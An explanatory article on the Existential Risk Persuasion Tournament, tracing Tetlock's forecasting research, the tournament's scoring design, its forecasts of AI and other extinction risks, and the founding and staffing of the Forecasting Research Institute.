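# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: its origins, organizers and funding

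## What earlier research led to a tournament on existential risk?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise held from June to October 2022. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The tournament's 169 participants estimated the chances of such disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, then tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were experts on a particular risk, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, or on existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, who had some of the best records in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in December 2022, published the results in July 2023. Both the tournament and the institute built on the work of Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University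 of Pennsylvania who had by then spent almost four decades measuring how good people's predictions are.

### Testing the experts

In 1984 Tetlock began collecting predictions from people whose work involved political and economic forecasting, and he kept at it for about twenty years. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, put the size of the study at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each participant looked at three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and rated the likelihood of each so that the ratings added up to ten. (Some accounts give a total of 82,361 predictions, which is roughly what one would get by counting each of the three ratings separately.)

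Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, which predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The finding became famous as a joke about dart-throwing chimpanzees, and Tetlock and Gardner complained in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the joke left out the detail. Experts beat chance most easily on questions that looked only one year ahead, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events to which experts in the 2005 study gave little or no chance happened.

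The more accurate experts differed from the less accurate ones in how they thought, not in their politics, credentials or access to secrets. Tetlock described two styles of thinking, using the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere and were very confident, while foxes drew on many sources, talked in probabilities and forecast somewhat better.

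The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was unfair to experts because the questions were hard and the answer ranges excluded absurd answers, which helped the imaginary chimpanzee that guessed at random. Collins relays the objection in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* and adds that the Berkeley undergraduates who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters did horribly. Caplan's objection to the chimpanzee comparison is fair, but the experts also did worse than extrapolation. Tetlock had promised anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, and the study had no public winners or losers. It measured how well experts usually forecast, not how well people could forecast with help, and this limitation matters more for the research that followed.

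### The intelligence agencies' competition

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became an early supporter of Tetlock's work, believed that people in US intelligence were alarmed by his findings, and that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, then set up a program to improve their forecasts. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page gives only the program's goal, which was to find better ways to draw out, weight and combine many people's judgments.

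The program, ACE for short, ran from 2010 to 2015, and forecasting began in September 2011. Five research teams competed. The intelligence community chose the questions, and each team could recruit its own forecasters and devise its own methods. Tetlock and his wife, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts that they were leaving Berkeley for Pennsylvania when IARPA finally accepted their application. This probably explains why IARPA lists the University of California, Berkeley among its contractors and not Pennsylvania.

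IARPA compared the teams by Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

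The Good Judgment Project won clearly. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. They outperformed the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group by 60%. Members of the control group worked alone and without training. From the summer of 2013, the project was the only research team in the program that IARPA still funded.

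### What made the forecasts better

Much of the project's scientific value comes from the experiments it ran inside the competition. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The team recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and ways of working, and paid each of them $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012.

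Training took about 45 minutes. The more effective of two versions taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Team members could share news, give reasons and criticize one another's arguments on a website. After the first year the researchers took the 60 top performers, about 2% of the total, named them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

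The table gives average scores for the second year, grouped by how far into a question's open period people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues used a two-sided Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". On this scale, an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.08, rather than the 0.04 it would score on the "yes" error alone, and the worst possible score is 2.

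| Condition, 2012–13 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. The effect of training was smaller and less consistent, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. These raw averages partly reflect which questions people chose to answer. The main analysis corrected for this by standardizing scores within each question, and training, teamwork and the elite teams all still improved accuracy.

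Tetlock and colleagues offer rough sizes for four sources of the project's advantage:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the advantage over other teams' forecasters.
- Training was worth about 10% over no training.
- Working in teams or prediction markets was worth about 10% over working alone.
- Better statistical methods of combining forecasts added 35% over a plain average.

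These figures have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. The elite teams are not among the four, and the paper gives no percentage for them.

The largest gain came from statistics. The best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters than to others, discounted old forecasts, and then "extremized" the result, or pushed it away from 50%. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the available evidence, so the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. One way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring them, for example, would turn an average of 70% into about 84%.

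If the superforecasters had succeeded only by luck, their scores would have slipped back toward the average in the second year, but they did not. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report the same for two years in a row. Effort certainly explained some of their success. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The researchers gave all the top performers the flattering title and talented teammates at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those benefits from the ability that got them selected. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this and planned further experiments on the effect of the title itself.

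### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Probably the most repeated claim about the project is that its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The evidence does not support this claim in its usual form. It traces back to *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 column by David Ignatius in The Washington Post, which attributes it to an unnamed participant in the project and cites no data.

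The analysts forecast separately from the teams in the ACE competition, though Open Philanthropy wrote as if they were one of those teams. They had a prediction market on a classified network, where people traded points on whether events would happen. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues later made a proper comparison between this market and the Good Judgment Project, using 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

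That method pooled forecasts from the project's survey participants, mostly ordinary forecasters with some superforecasters, and then weighted and extremized the result. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published the 30% figure, so its basis is unclear.

The comparison also mixes the effect of who made the forecasts with the effect of how they were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a post reviewing the evidence for the consultancy Arb, concluded that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the project's more sophisticated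 method of combining forecasts. It is also unclear whether the analysts' market tested expertise, since, as a commenter on the post noted, a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble.

It is still impressive that outsiders without secret information, whose forecasts were combined using good statistical methods, beat a prediction market of insiders who had it. But this does not establish that superforecasters are better than experts on the experts' own subjects, which makes it hard to know whom to believe when the two groups disagree about existential risk.

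### From accuracy to argument

The second half of *Forecasting Tournaments* proposes using tournaments to settle disputes as well as to produce rankings. Rival camps would agree in advance on questions that divide them and stake their reputations on the answers. Tetlock and colleagues conjectured that people who expect to be proved wrong in public would make more careful claims.

By 2016 Tetlock had a plan for "Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments", in which experts on both sides of a polarized issue would write and answer forecasting questions about it. Open Philanthropy's example of such an issue was the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. The XPT similarly had people with opposed views forecast the same questions and argue about their answers. But earlier tournaments relied on scoring forecasts against outcomes, which can't be done soon for long-term existential risks.

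### Why the method fails for extinction

Good Judgment Project questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters learned their scores and adjusted before the next question. Forecasters get no feedback on a prediction about 2100 for most of a lifetime, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score it. The evidence also doesn't show that people can forecast accurately that far ahead, since Tetlock's experts were already close to chance at five years.

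Forecasters also lack a base rate for human extinction. Its absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, since no one would be here to observe it if it had happened. By contrast, one question in the first year was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% because such clashes had occurred in about that share of past four-month periods.

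The China Sea question also shows that a single outcome is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The forecasters sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone. Such accidents average out over 199 questions, but extinction is only one question.

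The Brier score is poorly suited to comparing forecasts of very small probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 1%, a tenfold disagreement that could change how much a government ought to spend on prevention. If extinction does not occur, the first scores 0.000001 and the second 0.0001, a difference of 0.000099. Raising a forecast from 80% to 81% for an ordinary event that then happens changes the score by about forty times as much.

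That tiny gap also favors the lower number, whichever forecaster was right. If a hundred independent risks each have a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% probability that none of them happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats the one who was correct. Harsher scoring rules, such as the logarithmic one, widen the gap but do not remove the problem, because no sensible rule can favor the higher estimate until something happens.

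The earlier tournaments also had not tested forecasters on very low probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA's questions had sensible answers between 10% and 90%. When Mellers and colleagues checked whether stated probabilities matched real frequencies, they sorted forecasts into bins about five percentage points wide, so 0.1% and 1% would have fallen in the same bin. Extremizing is also risky at such low probabilities. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84% but would turn 1% into 0.01%, and there are no past human extinctions against which to check the adjustment.

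A tournament on existential risk could therefore reuse the recruits, the teams and the practice of giving numerical forecasts, but it needed another way to motivate people to forecast carefully. In 2021, Tetlock and three colleagues proposed a partial solution called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group.

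## How was the tournament designed, and did it do what was planned?

The plan for the XPT dates from the summer of 2021, when Tetlock applied for a grant with the economist Ezra Karger and the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov. They explained their thinking in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which they posted online in January 2022 and reissued in March as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. The paper lists ten challenges for a tournament on existential risk, a few of which shaped the XPT the most.

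Forecasting extinction involves a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Researchers can score a question about next year rigorously, but the answer may reveal little about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed asking both short-run and long-run questions. The short-run questions would provide early warning signs and show which forecasters were doing well. For the long-run questions, they would use reciprocal scoring.

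Another challenge is that bare probabilities persuade few people, so the paper proposed a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", the name under which Tetlock's team first advertised the XPT. Teams would write explanations meant to change other teams' forecasts, and would get credit only if the changes improved accuracy. For each reader, the credit is the improvement in that reader's Brier score, (*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)², where *p* is the first forecast, Δ is the change after reading, and *y* is the outcome. An explanation that moves a reader from 50% to 70% scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it doesn't. The rule is sensible for short-run questions, but it can't reward explanations about 2100 until the outcome is known.

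The researchers also had to decide how to mix generalists with specialists. They expected superforecasters to predict better and specialists to be better at finding early warning signs. They thought mixed teams had an even chance of outperforming both.

### How reciprocal scoring works

In its basic form, reciprocal scoring has four steps:

1. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and randomly split them into two independent groups.
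2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. When everyone has answered, the organizers calculate the squared difference between each prediction and the other group's actual median.
4. People with smaller differences earn larger prizes.

If the other group's median for extinction by 2100 is 1%, a guess of 2% has a squared error of (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001, and a guess of 10% has an error of 0.0081. The organizers can calculate these errors within days. But like the Brier score, the method barely distinguishes between very small probabilities.

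*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the natural answer to settle on is the most accurate one. The obvious objection is that the method rewards agreement even when forecasters agree on something false.

A prize for matching answers does not by itself favor careful ones. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by switching.

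To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that Anna always works hard and the others know at least one person does. They also assume that the prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and that everyone believes careful forecasters will arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too.

The final assumption is the weakest. It is plausible for forecasts of next month's oil price, but much less so for forecasts of human extinction, where the estimates of people who have studied the subject for years differ by a factor of ten or more.

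The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight a forecaster puts on the truth and π the weight on matching the others, the best forecast to submit is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

If everyone has independent and unbiased information, a forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is the same as their best guess about the truth, so they do best by reporting what they believe. But suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 5% and expects the others to average 1%. If the two numbers get equal weight, this forecaster should submit 3%, and a bigger prize would move the answer closer to 1%.

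Karger, Monrad and colleagues replied that people have little reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record. They also worried that forecasters would ignore information they thought the other team lacked, so they proposed large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They recommended anonymity to prevent friends on different teams from coordinating their answers. These precautions are reasonable, but none helps much if both teams share the same mistaken belief. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged that agreement between teams does not guarantee that their answer is true.

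### The evidence for it

In the main experiment, in June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked online participants ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. The questions were about June 30, less than four weeks away. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to make accurate forecasts, and another by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

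The researchers measured errors relative to the control group's, so lower scores are better. The median was −0.53 for people judged on accuracy, −0.52 for people under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which accounted for how people spread their probabilities over possible outcomes, people judged on accuracy did slightly better than those under reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51). The two groups with an incentive to be accurate spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

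This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to put in effort and that it reduces accuracy on short-run questions little, if at all, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100. The participants were also predicting the forecasts of people more skilled than themselves. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals' forecasts would have, and that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

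In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers judged that their recommendations held up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the country never adopted, so much of the case for the estimates rests on the teams' agreement.

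### From the proposal to the tournament

The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, partly funded the tournament. Its grant report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), paraphrases the original proposal. A panel of experts would choose the questions and forecast them first. Two groups of superforecasters would then answer the same questions, with reciprocal scoring for the long-run ones. The experts would next split between the groups and join them in writing the most persuasive case for each group's median forecast. Each group's pay would depend on how far it moved the other group's experts toward its own median.

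The tournament had four stages, which Karger described in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organizers asked for reasons as well as probabilities. The discussions produced more than five million words.

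| Element | Plan in 2021 | Tournament in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 long-run and 20 short-run | 59, of which 45 were shorter-run |
| Long-run scoring | Superforecasters predict the other superforecaster group's median | Participants predict the forecasts of both superforecasters and experts |
| Mixed teams | Experts help write the case for superforecasters' medians | Experts and superforecasters debate and revise their own forecasts |
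| Pay for persuasion | Depends on moving the other team's experts toward the superforecaster median | Bonuses for persuasive rationales |
| General public | Half see the forecasts, half also see the explanations | A survey for comparison |
| Later check | After one to three years, to see whether the tournament improved accuracy | In 2025, mainly comparing the accuracy of different groups |

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). FRI has also given the number as 172, probably because it counts each date separately.

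The original plan would have paid people to move experts toward the superforecasters' median, but in the tournament each side could try to persuade the other. This was an improvement because superforecasters had no track record on risks decades away, so their median was not known to be right.

The tournament kept reciprocal scoring in a modified form. As FRI explained in a post with Rose Hadshar, it applied to forecasts for years after 2030, and participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would say. An expert could therefore put the risk at 10% and still earn a good score by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say much less. This removed the pressure on participants to move their own forecasts toward the group's. However, the score rewarded them for knowing other people's opinions and did not directly reward their own forecasts, which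 are what most readers care about.

Other changes made the results less informative. The original plan was to use the public to measure the value of good explanations, but Karger described the public survey as a way to compare ordinary people's forecasts with those of the other groups. Because the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, they could not clearly settle the even-money bet on whether mixed teams do better.

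The larger number of questions also had a drawback. Everyone had to answer the main questions about existential risk, but each person received only a random selection of the 45 shorter-run ones. Karger later said there was too little data to measure whether people converged on the shorter-run questions during the tournament, and called this a flaw.

The design paper had warned that some questions could help people who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Because the funders had similar concerns, the organizers left the risk of engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about it in a survey afterward.

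### What the participants predicted

FRI's 2023 report gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
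| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| **Extinction caused by AI** | **0.38%** | **3%** |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups agreed closely on natural causes, which suggests that the experts were not simply more worried about everything. Scientists can use the historical record to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no such record for AI.

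Asya Bergal, who wrote the fund's account of the grant, thought the tournament's main value would be forecasts more credible than the existing ones. The best known of those were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*. The XPT did produce a much broader set of forecasts, with precise definitions that the organizers spent about six months writing. But the 3% figure came from only 29 AI experts, and Karger said there were about ten nuclear experts.

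### Why did so few people change their minds?

The researchers had expected discussion to bring participants closer together, but it didn't. On the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning, according to a post FRI wrote with Avital Morris.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when being wrong is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring was supposed to make people careful about distant events by giving them quick feedback. If this explanation is right, it evidently did not work well enough.

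Some participants blamed the format. In comments on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), they complained about slow written discussions, the amount of work and teammates they knew only as usernames. Anonymity makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for teammates to get to know each other. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

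More time might not have helped much, though. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later FRI project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the risk from AI. The worried group initially put the risk at about 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%, and their estimates barely moved closer together. Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments.

The short-run questions were also less useful than the researchers had hoped. On many of them, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers despite disagreeing strongly about existential risk, so the outcomes could not show which side was right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed a test for this problem, the "Evidence Ratio". It is the difference between the average long-run forecasts people would make if an indicator did or did not occur, divided by how much people would still disagree in each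 case. If the average forecast were 12% with the indicator and 4% without it, and the typical spread in each case were four percentage points, the ratio would be about 2. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score close to zero, because the result would barely change the average forecast.

Finding questions with a high ratio has been hard. In the later project on AI, the best short-run question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

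Reciprocal scores did not settle the matter either. People with higher scores tended to see less risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts scored that high. Superforecasters had higher scores overall, but Hadshar and FRI found that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's views.

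### How accurate were they?

In September 2025 FRI released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. According to FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant.

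Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
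| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This counts in the experts' favor, but the four results are not independent tests, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI. Someone can also expect fast AI progress without expecting extinction.

The experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate questions. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million.

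Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But as individuals, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found something similar among experts two decades earlier. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

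The researchers originally planned to use this check to find out whether the tournament had made people more accurate, but that is hard to establish because there are too few early forecasts on the shorter-run questions. They also hoped that short-run accuracy would help identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. So far it has not, because FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

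## Who organized the tournament, and when was the institute founded?

FRI often describes the XPT as a tournament it ran, but it announced its existence only six weeks after the tournament ended. The project began with Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov, who worked elsewhere.

Bergal and colleagues describe Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov as they were when they applied for funding in 2021. Tetlock was the best known of the three. Karger was an economist in the research group of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a superforecaster who had competed in several IARPA tournaments. Atanasov had worked for Tetlock and Mellers at the Good Judgment Project after finishing a doctorate, and later advised the team that won the last season of another IARPA contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. By 2021 he was helping to lead two projects on predicting clinical trial results.

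All three knew much more about forecasting than about existential risk, so Bergal asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people who worked on the subject. This was sensible, though it probably also tied the project more closely to a small community whose members already worried about extinction.

In their March 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues listed their affiliations as the Chicago Fed, a company called Pytho and the University of Pennsylvania. The call for participants that spring named the organizers only as "Phil Tetlock's research team". The tournament ran from June until October 31.

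### When did FRI begin?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced itself as "a new organization" on December 13, 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It accurately called the XPT "our group's recently completed project", since the group was older than the institute. Later descriptions are less exact. FRI's post with Hadshar on AI risk says that FRI ran the tournament in 2022, and in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* FRI wrote that "we convened 169 people". This shorthand is fair because largely the same people were involved, but it can mislead anyone trying to work out which grants paid for what.

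Public records give conflicting dates for the institute's founding. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* says it was formed in 2022 and lists a tax return for that year. 501c3lookup's *Forecasting Research Institute FRI* says it was "established in February 2023", but that is when the Internal Revenue Service ruled on its tax exemption. The same page shows a tax period ending in December 2022, so FRI must have existed by then. The 2021 date sometimes given fits the grant application, not the institute. Cause IQ gives no month, so FRI may have existed on paper while the tournament was still going on.

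The announcement also put the number of participants at over 200, compared with 169 in the report. The higher figure may include people who signed up but never submitted a forecast.

### Who did what?

The announcement named a core team of six: Tetlock, Karger, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Page was the first chief executive. According to Intellispect, which reproduces FRI's 2023 tax return, he held the post until July 2023, the month the report came out, and Rosenberg took over.

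The report has eleven authors: Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Molly Hickman, Rose Hadshar, Kayla Gamin, Taylor Smith, Bridget Williams, McCaslin, Stephen Thomas and Tetlock. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, but this list isn't alphabetical, so Karger is probably first because he did the most work. Psychologists often put the senior researcher last, where Tetlock is listed.

The most detailed credits are in the post with Hadshar, though they cover the work on that post but not necessarily the whole tournament. They list Rosenberg for managing the work, Jacobs and Hickman for data analysis, and Williams and Coralie Consigny for fact-checking and editing.

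| Person | Known work on the tournament | Role at FRI |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Tetlock | Applied for the grant, co-wrote the design paper and the report | President and chief scientist |
| Ezra Karger | Applied for the grant, first author of the design paper and the report | Research director |
| Pavel Atanasov | Applied for the grant, co-wrote the design paper | Not on the founding team |
| Josh Rosenberg | Managed work on the AI results, co-wrote the report | Chief executive since July 2023 |
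| Michael Page | Not an author of the report | Chief executive until July 2023 |
| Zachary Jacobs | Analyzed data, co-wrote the report | Founding team |
| Molly Hickman | Analyzed data, co-wrote the report | Joined the published work after the announcement |
| Tegan McCaslin | Co-wrote the report | Founding team, later a board member |
| Rose Hadshar | Co-wrote the report and the post on AI risk | Not on the founding team |

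Atanasov's role shrank the most, and the 2023 report acknowledges him only as a reader. He had his own research to run, so this doesn't necessarily mean he disagreed with the others.

Tetlock is still the Annenberg University Professor at the University of Pennsylvania, according to its *Research Team* page. FRI's 2023 tax return shows him working 30 hours a week for the institute without pay. The other directors that year included Jennifer Lerner, Eva Vivalt, and Lyle Ungar. Ungar had worked with Tetlock and Mellers on the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

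The institute reported three employees on the return, but its description of the year's work lists eight full-time employees and more than 20 part-time and outside collaborators. It spent about $814,000 on outside services that year, more than twice what it paid its officers, so it probably hired many of these people as contractors.

### How did the organizers find participants?

The organizers recruited superforecasters with the help of the company Good Judgment. Experts were harder to find. The team wrote to organizations working on existential risk, to university departments and to research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

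The appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone who was unsure to apply. Applicants had until May 13 to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. They had to be able to spend at least three hours a week forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. The appeal also promised a training module that had improved accuracy in an earlier randomized trial.

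It included endorsements from two people forum readers would have known. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, said taking part would be "a very high-impact activity". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had read an internal summary, called the tournament "an exciting project".

The tournament advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For the minimum of 36 to 48 hours, $2,000 works out to about $42 to $56 an hour. The real rate was probably lower for many people, since one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Ten people who completed the sign-up form would also win $2,000 each, and accurate answers to some of the form's forecasting questions improved their chances.

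More than 500 people expressed interest. This figure is from the 2025 journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, in which the AI model Claude compared the report and the article at the request of The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organizers then chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war and 9 on climate change.

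The organizers defined expertise broadly. The 80 experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs but also graduate students, and many did not study human extinction full-time. Only 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year, or about four hours a week, working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Some of the other experts may have been specialists in fields such as machine learning who did not think of their jobs as work on existential risk.

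### 80 experts or 89?

The report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post with Hadshar mistakenly swaps these numbers. Its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI, more than its stated total of 80, and the report's five groups of experts add up to 80.

The dropout figures also suggest that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, not the reverse. According to the passage from the journal article in *Deep Analysis*, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Those starting numbers give the reported dropout rates of 19% and 51%, while the reversed numbers would give 10% and 56%.

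### Did the sample exaggerate the experts' fears?

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement think AI could cause human extinction, so the tournament may have compared superforecasters with effective altruists as much as with experts.

The effect on a median could be large. Suppose every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't. The median of the whole group would then fall at the 86th percentile of the experts who hadn't, because they made up 58% of the group and 50/58 is 86%. The real effect must be smaller, since the two sets of estimates surely overlapped. Meetup attendance is also a crude measure of belief, because it counts people who went once out of curiosity and misses people who have read the forum for years without attending one.

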